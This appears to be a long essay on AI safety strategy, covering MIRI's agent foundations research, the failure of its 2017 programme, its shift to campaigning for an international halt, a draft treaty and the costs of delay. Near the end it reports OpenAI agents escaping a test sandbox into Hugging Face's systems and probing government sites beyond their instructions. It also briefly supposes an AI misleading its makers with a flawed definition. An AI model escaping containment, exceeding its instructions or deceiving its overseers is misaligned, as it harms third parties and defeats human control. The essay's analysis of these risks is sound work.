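One problem on the agenda was logical uncertainty, which is doubt about things that already follow from what one knows. Soares and Fallenstein describe a box containing a complicated machine, which takes in a ball at the top and releases it from one of two chutes. Someone who does not know which machine is in the box can use ordinary probability theory to learn from watching it. But someone who has studied the machine's plans may still be unable to work out where the ball will go. The theory cannot represent her doubt, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of what she knows.

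Arithmetic gives a simple example of the difficulty. If A implies B, probability theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. That fact follows from the same axioms as 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect reasoner must be equally sure of both. No real reasoner is that sure of everything its axioms imply, including an AI that has to predict what a piece of software will do before running it.

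*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a partial solution by treating a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 30 per cent means a price of 30 cents. Each day a theorem prover adds to the list of proved statements, and the reasoner announces its prices. Computer programs called traders then buy and sell at those prices. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader that runs reasonably fast can exploit it.

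This makes the reasoner sensible. If it kept pricing the claim "this digit of pi is a 7" at 30 cents for digits that nobody has computed yet, a trader could sell one share for each digit, pay out $1 about one time in ten, and gain about 20 cents a digit on average, forever. The prices of a logical inductor must therefore settle near 10 cents, unless some fast program can predict the digits better. Similarly, if the price of a statement kept rising and falling, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high, so every price must eventually settle.

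Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can meet this standard. Each day their algorithm adds a few more traders, limits what each can lose and combines their orders. It then searches for prices at which the combination can gain almost nothing. A shorter version of their paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), lists twelve properties that people had wanted from such a reasoner. The team designed the method to have only two of these properties, and the other ten followed. The two were that a computer can carry it out and that practical betting strategies cannot exploit it.

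One of those ten was important for an AI that rewrites itself. Such an AI would try to check that its successor reasons soundly. But Gödel showed that a consistent and sufficiently powerful logical system cannot prove its own consistency, so an AI that relies on strict proof cannot prove that a successor with the same logic is sound. A logical inductor expects its future beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones, and it avoids the paradoxes that usually arise when a system reasons about itself.

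Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power, most of its guarantees hold only in the very long run, and it has no way to choose which questions to work on. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, said the point was to have a theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, not the algorithm itself. A few years earlier, nobody could write down any such theory. He called this kind of progress "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense.

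The result also illustrates how hard it is to predict a theory's lead time. The statistician I. J. Good had described the problem by 1950, and philosophers worked on it for decades. MIRI put it on its agenda in 2014 and had a strong partial answer two years later. But the problem was only part of one of the agenda's six main topics.

### A nearer deadline and a new programme

In 2017 MIRI reported that its research staff had on average become moderately more confident that AGI would arrive before 2035, though they still disagreed about timelines. More money and talent were entering AI, and several leading laboratories now openly aimed at AGI. The staff were also impressed by AlphaGo, which had gone from losing to professional players to dominating the best ones within months, without any large conceptual advance. This suggested that matching human abilities in other areas might take fewer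 new ideas.

As MIRI's expected timeline shortened, it began to prefer projects that could produce results sooner. It also thought that if AGI came soon, it would probably resemble the machine learning systems of the day, so a theory of ideal reasoners would have to apply to neural networks that nobody had designed with the theory in mind.

The same update rates progress on each part of the agenda from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), based on the year's largest result.

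| Problem | 2015 | 2016 | Forecast for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty, and learning about a world that contains the learner | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reasoning about smarter successors | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Coping with designers' mistakes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Giving a system the right values | 1 | 2 | 1 |

MIRI had made good progress on how an ideal mind should reason but very little on how to correct a flawed one or choose its goals. In 2015 and 2016 it predicted modest progress on coping with mistakes, and both times made only limited progress. MIRI was judging its own work, but the scores are not flattering, and the lowest are for the problems closest to safety. Its forecasts for 2017 were low partly because researchers were spending more of their time on the new programme.

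In November 2018, Soares described that programme, which was based on ideas from Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and himself. One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its numbers to reduce its errors. The researchers wanted a method that was as widely useful but that people could understand and direct from the start. They also looked for parts of thinking that a program could carry out in a way people could inspect, and ran experiments on deeper alignment problems than researchers had yet put into software.

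MIRI could speed up the new work by hiring, because good software engineers could contribute to it, while agent foundations had depended on an unusual kind of mathematician. Soares wrote that speed was essential. He still expected most outsiders to see the work as academic, and said it would not involve sorting pictures of cats any time soon.

MIRI responded to a shorter expected timeline with a plan that may have needed more time than the old one. It thought an early AGI would probably be built on familiar machine learning, yet it set out to replace the way such systems learn, because it thought an AGI built on similar principles would be too opaque to align, however much researchers improved its reliability. If that was right, improving existing methods would fail on any timeline. But a replacement had to be invented, tested and made good enough for AGI developers to adopt, while a whole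 industry kept improving gradient descent.

### Keeping the results private

In the same update, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. He worried that a good theory of alignment might also help people build AGI, and he used two comparisons to explain when it would.

Nobody could tell in advance whether publishing alignment theory would bring AGI nearer. The theory might turn out like interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds so that rounding errors cannot grow unnoticed. That makes calculations more reliable but no faster, and in that case MIRI should publish everything. But if alignment theory was more like probability theory, publishing it could speed up AGI. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat by itself, but researchers relied on it when they invented the programs that can.

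The danger of publishing a new theory depended on the timeline. If deep learning was already close to AGI, as Soares thought possible, the theory would hardly have time to influence how people built AGI, so secrecy mattered more if AGI was far away. MIRI's staff disagreed about when AGI would arrive, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if it came soon.

He also thought secrecy would speed up the research. Some staff had noticed that they avoided promising ideas because they had not yet considered whether those ideas were dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where they knew nothing would be shared outside the group. Secrecy would also save them the time of explaining half-formed ideas to strangers.

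Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and judge researchers, raise money and get outside comments. Losing those comments was probably the worst of these drawbacks because the programme had so few measurable results. Specialists had been able to point out a mistake in MIRI's published mathematics the day it appeared, but now only colleagues who already shared its assumptions could do so. Outsiders who might have learned from a failure would never see the details.

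### Why the 2017 programme ended

In December 2019 MIRI thought it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later MIRI (2020) published Soares's judgement that the project had "largely failed". He said he and Yudkowsky had lost hope partly because they were "moving too slowly, given our sense of how far off AGI may be". The difficulty of alignment also mattered, since a harder problem needs more time.

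Soares was unsure why the work had gone badly. The team might have carried out a good idea poorly, the subject might be very hard, or the underlying theory might be wrong. More years might have shown which it was. Several people, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory, and some staff stayed on to try to rescue it, but this took time away from looking for a better plan. The deadline made MIRI's leaders less willing to wait to learn why the work had failed, though it did not cause the failure.

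MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million in 2020, about three times its planned budget for 2017, and received about $6.4 million in contributions, so lack of money was not the problem. Some staff who had worked on the programme left, and others began new experiments.

The statement was about the programme begun in 2017. Work on agent foundations had continued alongside it, and MIRI named two recent pieces of that work as its most interesting public research of the year. Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" drop the usual assumption that an agent is separate from its surroundings and connected to them by fixed inputs and outputs. In his framework, the boundary between agent and surroundings depends on how one chooses to divide a situation.

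The other was "infra-Bayesianism", by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel. A standard Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of hypotheses about the world and assumes that one of them is correct. An agent much smaller than its world cannot describe every detail of it, so all its hypotheses may be false. Kosoy and Appel allow a hypothesis to describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. The agent then chooses the course of action with the best guaranteed result. MIRI liked the framework because it seemed to apply to many of the field's problems at once.

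### Agent foundations after MIRI

MIRI kept its agent foundations team at the same size in 2021 and 2022 and did not try to expand it. In June 2024 it announced that Garrabrant and his colleagues would leave to continue as independent researchers (MIRI, 2024). AI had advanced quickly, and Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI had considered changing the team's focus, or keeping it as an independent group that raised its own money, but decided against both.

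By the standard set out at the start, MIRI's leaders abandoned agent foundations in 2024, citing a lack of time, but the researchers working on it did not. That August, Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for over a month and had not found funding, but was mostly setting that worry aside to get back to his research. By then MIRI had made public persuasion and policy its priority, though it still supported some alignment research at the end of the year (MIRI, 2024).

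Other theorists were already taking different approaches. Kosoy has continued to develop a mathematical account of agents based on learning theory, which studies what a system can learn from limited data. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, studies whether different minds that learn about the same world will form similar concepts. He thinks they often will, because a good concept summarises the information that matters from a distance. If he is right, the diamond problem becomes easier, because a trained network would probably contain something close to our concept of diamond, which researchers could look for.

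The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, starts from the neural networks that companies already train. It looks for ways to estimate how a network will behave on untested inputs, using arguments that fall short of proof. This problem is closely related to logical uncertainty, because the network's behaviour already follows from its weights but is too complicated to work out. The approach is also the one best suited to short timelines, since developers could use it without replacing gradient descent. Christiano moved to the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 as its head of AI safety.

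Some public money has since become available for theory. In July 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute announced a fund of about £15 million for alignment research, including work on learning theory and computational complexity theory. That is roughly three times what MIRI received in 2020, but it has to cover many other kinds of alignment research.

### Waiting for time, or for an idea

Theoretical research is a reasonable investment for someone who expects AGI to come late. It costs much less than brain emulation or genetics research because it doesn't require microscopes or clinics.

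A halt would also give theorists more time. The doubts MIRI (2024) expressed about technical research in its January strategy update applied only if policy failed to provide that time. But Soares and Yudkowsky think people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of ability, even during a halt. They think uploading or another form of enhancement should first be used to produce smarter researchers, so their objection to agent foundations is partly about who would do it. A halt long enough for ordinary mathematicians to do the work might satisfy Garrabrant or Kosoy without persuading Soares and Yudkowsky.

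Lisa Thiergart, a colleague at MIRI, disagreed with the decision to put research second. She thought MIRI could contribute most through research in the medium and long term, and suggested that its experience with agent foundations could help regulators develop safety standards. Such work could be useful well before anyone had a complete theory.

A reader of the same update thought MIRI was giving up too early, because somebody might solve alignment, or at least become much less confused about it, within ten years. Only about ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach, and many of them started from similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was out of reach. Conceptual progress can also be sudden. Einstein published special relativity and several other major results in a single year, while Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the key ideas of relativity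 but didn't complete the theory.

The small number of people is a good reason to fund more of them, especially if they begin from different assumptions. The example from physics is less encouraging because, according to the same reader, physicists had spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein's sudden insight. The famous years are also identifiable only in hindsight. Someone choosing a plan in 2024 could not know whether the field was one year from its breakthrough or fifty.

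### Can AI do the mathematics?

"Logical Induction", a 2016 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues, opens with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a statement with plenty of evidence but no proof. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the conjecture. AI had already solved the Navier–Stokes problem and proved the Unique Games Conjecture that autumn. A system that can do this could very probably have proved the paper's theorems, once somebody had stated them.

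Proofs are also unusually safe to delegate to AI. In 2015 MIRI warned against trusting an unreliable reasoner to design reliable reasoning. But a program such as Lean can check every step of a proof, so people can rely on the result without trusting the AI that found it.

A checked proof shows only that a conclusion follows from the definitions, which may leave out something important. With the circuit from 2002, for example, someone could give a valid proof that a design works correctly on a board without radio waves, but the real circuit would still pick up radio signals from the computer next to it.

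The famous problems that AI solved in 2026 were already clearly defined. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and mathematicians agreed on what would count as a proof. By contrast, Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that it was unclear what would count as a satisfactory solution to logical uncertainty. Other alignment questions are even vaguer. In 2018 Soares gave the example of finding a "loophole-free" way to limit how much optimisation happens inside a system. There is nothing to prove until someone defines how to measure optimisation, and a bad definition would itself be a loophole.

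AI that proves theorems quickly can still help people choose definitions. In 2013 Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined an attractive way to assign probabilities to logical statements. The same year, Will Sawin and Demski proved that no computer could even approximate it. The best evidence for logical induction also came from proofs, which showed that ten desirable properties followed from a definition designed to give two. With today's AI, a researcher could test many candidate definitions this way and quickly discard most of them.

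Researchers would still have to decide which properties to test for, and whether a system that had them would be safe. AI can suggest answers here too. The new construction in the Unique Games proof is evidence that AI can invent useful concepts, at least when a proof checker can show whether they work. But no program can check whether a definition captures what people want from an AI, and a system with reasons to mislead its makers could suggest a definition with a flaw they would not notice. Soares and Fallenstein gave this reason in 2014 for not giving such problems to a highly intelligent AI that might manipulate its programmers.

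They also argued that people must understand a task before they can delegate it. Someone who knows probability theory can ask a machine for better approximations to ideal Bayesian reasoning, but someone who had never heard of probability would struggle to explain what she wanted or to tell whether she had got it. This worry is weaker if judging a definition is much easier than inventing one, as it sometimes is. For example, people had looked for something like the market rule for logical inductors for decades, but it takes only a paragraph to explain.

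How much time AI saves depends on how much of the work it speeds up. In the earlier example, a theory needs forty consecutive years of work. AI that made every proof instantaneous would cut this to twenty years if proofs took half the time, or to four if they took nine-tenths. The forecaster who gives AGI a 7 per cent chance of arriving each year would put the chance of finishing the theory before AGI arrives at about 5 per cent without AI's help, 23 per cent with twenty years left and 75 per cent with four.

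Those figures assume that AI speeds up only the theory, but it is also speeding up AI development, by a factor of 1.7 according to the AI 2027 group's latest estimate. AI brings theorists closer to finishing in time only if it shortens their remaining work by a larger factor than it shortens the wait for AGI. Developers have an advantage because they can test most of their ideas by training a model and measuring its performance, while a theorist with a new definition of a safe goal has no comparable test.

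## Why did some planners turn to halting AI development?

When a plan needs more years than its supporters expect to have, they can look for a faster plan or try to postpone AGI. MIRI's leaders tried to postpone it, campaigning from 2023 for an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI. A halt could also give researchers time to finish developing brain emulation and intelligence amplification. By December 2026, supporters of a halt had published a book, drafted a treaty and filed a lawsuit. But the American and Chinese governments had not agreed to a halt, and the pauses in training that OpenAI announced that year were short.

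### Moving the deadline

Supporters of a halt treat the date of AGI as partly a policy choice, while most forecasters treat it as something to predict. While an effective halt lasts, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year is close to zero, and work on safety plans that need a long time can continue.

The plan to raise intelligence through genetics needs at least 36 years. If AGI has a 7 per cent chance of arriving each year, the plan has about a 7 per cent chance of finishing first. A five-year pause starting now would raise that to only about 11 per cent. If governments instead agreed five years from now to an indefinite halt, and the halt had a 4 per cent chance of collapsing each year, the plan's chance would be about 20 per cent, even counting every collapse as a failure.

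That last figure applies only if governments agree to a halt. If there is only a one in ten chance that they will, the plan's chance of finishing rises from 7 per cent to less than 9. A halt would greatly improve a slow plan's chances, but someone deciding today whether to start such a plan should not count on a halt.

### MIRI changes course

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced the change in January 2024. MIRI's top priority was now to persuade the major governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it away from malicious or careless users. MIRI would use public communication to support that aim and continue its research at a lower priority. If governments were not ready for a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to shut down a dangerous project,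 or the whole field, later.

MIRI had long thought a technical solution likelier than an agreement to halt AI development, despite slow technical progress, because such an agreement would be so hard to reach and enforce. It changed its view partly because its staff had less hope of solving alignment in time. Its own research programme had failed in 2020, and GPT-4 made it seem that AGI might need few further ideas. The staff also had more hope of political action, because people outside the field had responded better than they expected. At a 2023 US Senate forum on AI attended by MIRI's Malo Bourgon, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

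These two reasons are not equally well supported. Senators give up nothing by listening to a warning, but a halt would require governments to forgo a technology that they expect to bring wealth and military power. MIRI said that it thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed and that it chose this work because every other plan looked worse. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the goal as stopping frontier development for long enough to find "some realistic path forward", which leaves open what that path would be.

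Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, published her disagreement in a footnote to the announcement. She accepted that pushing for regulation could help in the short term, but she thought persuading decision-makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus were more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. She wanted MIRI to hire more experimental researchers and give government advisers technical evidence, whereas MIRI planned to offer the public philosophical arguments. She also thought someone urgently needed to work out which measurements regulators could use to decide whether a system was safe.

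Her three years were almost over by December 2026, and her forecast about regulation had held up well. Congress had not regulated AI, while the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. But the companies became more cautious after their own systems misbehaved, so those calls are only weak evidence that technical arguments would have persuaded them earlier.

Readers of the announcement were divided. One wrote that if alignment work could not be sped up, someone had to slow down capabilities. Another predicted that MIRI would have little political influence but would put people off technical research. A third worried that if alignment research seemed to be going well in a few years, even misleadingly, people might stop listening to MIRI because it had told them the research was too hard. MIRI did not know whether the donors who had funded its research would also fund policy work,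 though at the end of 2024 it had reserves of about $16 million, enough for two years.

### Smarter people before safer AI

Yudkowsky and Soares see the halt as a way to make the older plans possible, since they want enhanced or uploaded researchers to take over alignment work. *HIA and X-risk part 1* describes intelligence amplification as Yudkowsky's main plan once people have delayed AGI, and notes that he expects the delay to be unstable.

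Soares also argued that regulators would find it hard to tell when it was safe to resume work on AI, because nobody has a reliable test for that. It is much easier to tell whether an emulation or an enhanced person thinks well, and a failed attempt is far less dangerous. A government could therefore permit work on emulation and enhancement during a halt without having to judge a theory of alignment.

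Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's researchers to alchemists in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Alchemists could not tell the difference between feeling that they had discovered how to make gold and actually knowing how. That was usually harmless, since an alchemist who was wrong could try again. But a mistake with superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, might kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that researchers a step or two smarter than Einstein or John von Neumann would notice their own wishful thinking and expect success only when they were going to succeed.

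Einstein's career gives only partial support to this hope. As they point out, he worked out general relativity with very little experimental evidence, but he spent most of his last thirty years on a unified theory of physics that failed. His intelligence helped him find the right answer once, but it did not let him reliably recognize when he was wrong. His failure does not refute their claim, which is about people cleverer than Einstein, but nobody has met such a person to test it on.

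They also concede that a team with the power to build superintelligence might seize control. To reduce that risk, they would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them in a well-designed institution. Even then, they expect the team to need years or decades, and they say the plan would not help people survive a breakthrough in 2028 or 2032. In their view, the AI industry has to stop first because enhanced researchers could not win a race against it.

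One reader asked MIRI whether people should work on uploading now instead of waiting for a halt to AI development. The reader reasoned that a short or fragile halt would require trained researchers from the start, whereas an indefinite one would leave time to build the field from nothing. Another reader replied that uploading was decades away and dangerous AI only a few years away, so all the effort should go into stopping AI. The first reader is right that the two kinds of work complement each other, but until there is a halt, an extra person contributes more by working toward one, because without it the uploading researchers will probably run out of time.

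### A book and a draft treaty

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written for the public, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die, and that governments should therefore ban advanced AI worldwide. Late that year, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable. The statement set no end date, so the prohibition could last as long as any of the early plans needed.

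MIRI's governance researchers then drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Companies could keep using their existing models but could not train new ones on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about four times the upper limit to train. Governments would also restrict research that makes general AI more capable, but would allow specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

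The halt would last until the danger had passed, which might take decades. Before lifting it, governments might require alignment researchers to have solved problems reliably for years and to agree on which methods work. The coalition has to be broad because a narrower halt gains much less time, as the table shows. The durations for national halts are rough estimates from 2025 by Scher and colleagues.

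| Who stops | What ends the stop | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| One company | It finishes its safety work, or rivals catch up | Days to months |
| The United States | The nearest Chinese company catches up | About six months |
| The United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere | The next country catches up | Perhaps a couple of years |
| Every country, with enforcement | Governments agree that it is safe to continue, or the treaty fails | Potentially decades |

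### Company pauses in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). In September it paused the training of its latest models after finding that agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). That pause lasted less than two weeks. The company also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

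OpenAI paused to repair particular safeguards and meant to resume afterward. Even if every company had joined its September pause, the genetic plan's chance of finishing before AGI would have risen by less than 0.02 percentage points. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and that the leading companies preferred to speak of "pacing". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* uses the term to mean joint action by the companies, along with government incentives and monitoring, so that safety keeps up with capabilities. Pacing may make each new model safer, but it isn't meant to delay AGI for decades.

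In November, four advocacy groups asked a judge in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) is based on a Californian law against unfair business practices. The groups argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems, and they quote the companies' own warnings, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly".

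A court can act without a treaty, but its order would bind only these American companies. If the groups won everything they asked for and no other country followed, the result would resemble the second row of the table, a gain of about six months. The lawsuit could matter more if it pushed the American government to negotiate.

President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay ahead. The same week, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety, but the agreement does not commit either country to stop anything. It is compatible with the plan of Scher and colleagues, who propose starting with modest steps of this kind and building up to the full treaty.

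### How long does a treaty take?

A halt would also take time to arrange, perhaps as long as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did. The United Nations endorsed the idea of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in December 1961. Governments began signing it in July 1968, and it took effect in March 1970, a little over eight years after the endorsement. China and France, which both had nuclear weapons, did not join until 1992.

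The Partial Test Ban Treaty was quicker, taking five years from the first formal talks to entry into force. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began those talks in October 1958 and made little progress for years. They tried again after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, settled the text in under two weeks in July 1963, and brought the treaty into force that October, less than a year after the crisis. They succeeded partly by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

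| Forecaster's yearly chance of AGI | One-year treaty is in time | Five-year treaty is in time | Eight-year treaty is in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 99 per cent | 95 per cent | 92 per cent |
| 7 per cent | 93 per cent | 70 per cent | 56 per cent |

By this test a treaty does far better than emulation or genetics, because it would take years rather than decades. But the table makes a treaty look more promising than it should, because it assumes that governments eventually agree and sets the deadline at AGI. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin earlier, before AI can automate AI research. The AI 2027 group expects AI to reach that ability in 2027, so on its forecast a treaty might come too late even if governments concluded it as quickly as they did the test ban after the Cuban missile crisis.

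People with such short timelines must hope for something quicker than a treaty. The nuclear powers informally stopped testing weapons in November 1958, when their talks began. Two governments could similarly order their companies to stop developing AI while they negotiated, and MIRI's "off switch" would make that easier. But an informal halt is much less secure than a treaty with inspectors, and the one on nuclear tests lasted less than three years.

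### Could governments enforce a halt?

Sceptics doubt that governments could detect cheating. Scher and colleagues reply that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. Under their proposal, governments would locate existing chips, track new ones and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 NVIDIA H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. This answers the objection well as long as dangerous AI needs a large data centre.

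Better algorithms could change that. The computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit would achieve after ten years what had once required 59,000 times as much computation. The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well as chips. Even so, slow progress that is harmless in a short halt could undermine a long one. If the ban worked well and held progress to 20 per cent a year, secret and accidental discoveries would still make training about six times as efficient in ten years, and about 700 times in the 36 years that the genetic plan needs.

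Inspectors would find research harder to monitor than chips. Scher and colleagues rely partly on the small number of people with the necessary skills. There are only thousands or tens of thousands of them, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how such inspections might work but leaves open which research to ban. It also warns that the choice of inspectors affects each country's security, so governments must weigh that risk against the confidence inspections give them.

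Counting researchers becomes less useful as AI does more of the research. Scher and colleagues warned that once AI could substantially automate its own development, governments would also have to control how people use existing models, which would require more invasive measures. They thought their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025. The AI 2027 group estimates that AI has since begun to speed up its own development. A treaty signed now would therefore probably need stricter terms than the draft.

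It is also unclear what should happen to a country that cheats. The draft begins with diplomacy and sanctions but allows stronger measures to disrupt a dangerous project, which could mean a military confrontation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, lists the response to violations among the questions governments still have to answer. Critics add that a dictator could use a system for tracking chips and scientists. Scher and colleagues accept this danger but think the present course is worse, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of an obedient superintelligence.

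### What happens when a halt ends?

A halt may also make progress more sudden once it ends. If chips and algorithms keep improving while companies are barred from training larger models, the first developer to resume could make several years' progress at once, and people would have had no chance to adapt to the systems in between. The truce on nuclear testing ended in much the same way when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and exploded the largest bomb in history within two months.

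The research restrictions are meant to keep algorithms from improving, and governments could end the halt gradually, through a single project that all of them monitor. Those measures would help if the halt ended as planned, but much less if it collapsed. The draft treaty allows companies to keep their chips and make more, so that people can go on using existing AI. If a country expelled the inspectors, it could quickly start training on those chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild. That would make the halt much safer, but it would be much harder to win support for it.

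The objection is strongest if people achieve nothing during the halt. They might be better off after a twenty-year halt that produced working emulations or a sound theory of alignment, even if AI then advanced abruptly. Without either, they would face the same problem with less warning. Supporters therefore need to plan how to use a halt as well as how to bring one about.

### The cost of waiting

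If superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, even a perfectly enforced halt would lead to deaths that it could have prevented. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness, since about 170,000 people die every day. Suppose people now have 40 more years to live on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice is to launch it now or never, launching it increases their life expectancy if the risk of it killing everyone is below 97 per cent. If it added only 20 years to each life, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

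People can also wait while safety improves. In Bostrom's basic model, the best delay for those alive today is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching now, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ is the present yearly death rate (1/40) and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50 per cent, the best delay is nine years. If it starts at 99 per cent and falls by only a hundredth each year, the best delay is about 35 years. MIRI's leaders hold views close to this last case, so they could accept the model and still want a halt of several decades.

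The model assumes that the risk declines steadily, but a halt for enhancement might reduce it little until the new researchers had finished their work. Suppose they needed 36 years and reduced the risk to 10 per cent. On Bostrom's figures, the halt would give people alive today a longer expected life than an immediate launch only if the present risk is above about 62 per cent. Someone who shares Amodei's estimate of 25 per cent and cares only about people now alive should therefore reject this plan.

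Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of the calculation. Including them could reverse the result, because extinction would also prevent every later life. In 2003 he argued that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction. Medicine could also make waiting less harmful. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, a fifty-year delay would do them no more harm than a delay of less than ten years does today. The draft treaty permits specialised AI, so medical research could continue during the halt, though probably more slowly than with superintelligence.

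Under many of the assumptions he considers, Bostrom recommends moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the real system. He also fears that an early halt would push development into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can predict when a system will become dangerous, so developers who plan to stop at the last moment may stop too late.

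Their worry gained some support in 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a test of their hacking abilities got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards for the test and has since tightened its procedures, so a later system might be easier to contain. But Bostrom's late pause relies on researchers being able to study a far more capable system without letting it escape.

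## Have plans also failed by expecting too little time?

Some early planners had far more time than they expected. In 1999 the future founder of MIRI hoped to build smarter-than-human AI by 2010, and he dismissed brain emulation as too slow to matter. Expecting too little time can also stop people from starting slow projects that would have been useful later. Genetic enhancement and brain emulation might be much further along today if somebody had funded them properly in 2011, though there would still be no genetically enhanced adult researchers or emulated human brains.

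### A target date of 2010

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) explained how a small group might bring about the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's. He wanted his project to finish by 2010, and preferably by 2005. Other enthusiasts also expected the Singularity fairly soon. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) recalls saying in 1993 that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

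His deadline came from nanotechnology, machines that could build almost anything atom by atom. He expected armies to turn it into weapons that could kill everyone, and he wanted a superintelligence built first to prevent this. For each important technology, he estimated when it would arrive if progress continued at its current pace and none of the others came first.

| Technology | His estimate | Situation in December 2026 |
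|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 | Nothing like the machines he feared |
| Adults re-engineered to reason better | 2015 | None |
| AI | 2020 | AI solves famous mathematical problems, but people disagree about whether it is AGI |
| Headbands that raise intelligence by linking brain and computer | 2020 | None |
| Adults with brains enhanced in childhood | 2030 | No such children |
| Brain emulation | 2040 | Models that reproduce parts of a fly's behaviour |

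He then, in effect, applied the lead-time test. To arrive before nanotechnology, AI would have to come ten years early and emulation thirty years early. AI also seemed easier to speed up with money. He concluded that getting emulation in time was "basically impossible".

The project would begin with Flare, a new programming language, and a free AI framework to help programmers write and debug software. Companies would adopt the framework to save money, and their improvements to it would help the project. The last step was a "seed AI", less capable than a person at first but able to redesign itself repeatedly, each time with more intelligence. Yudkowsky guessed that the project would need about $100,000 to start, with $300,000 available to keep it going for three years. He wanted it to be able to move abroad or continue anonymously if governments tried to ban AI, though twenty-four years later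 he was asking governments to impose a worldwide ban himself.

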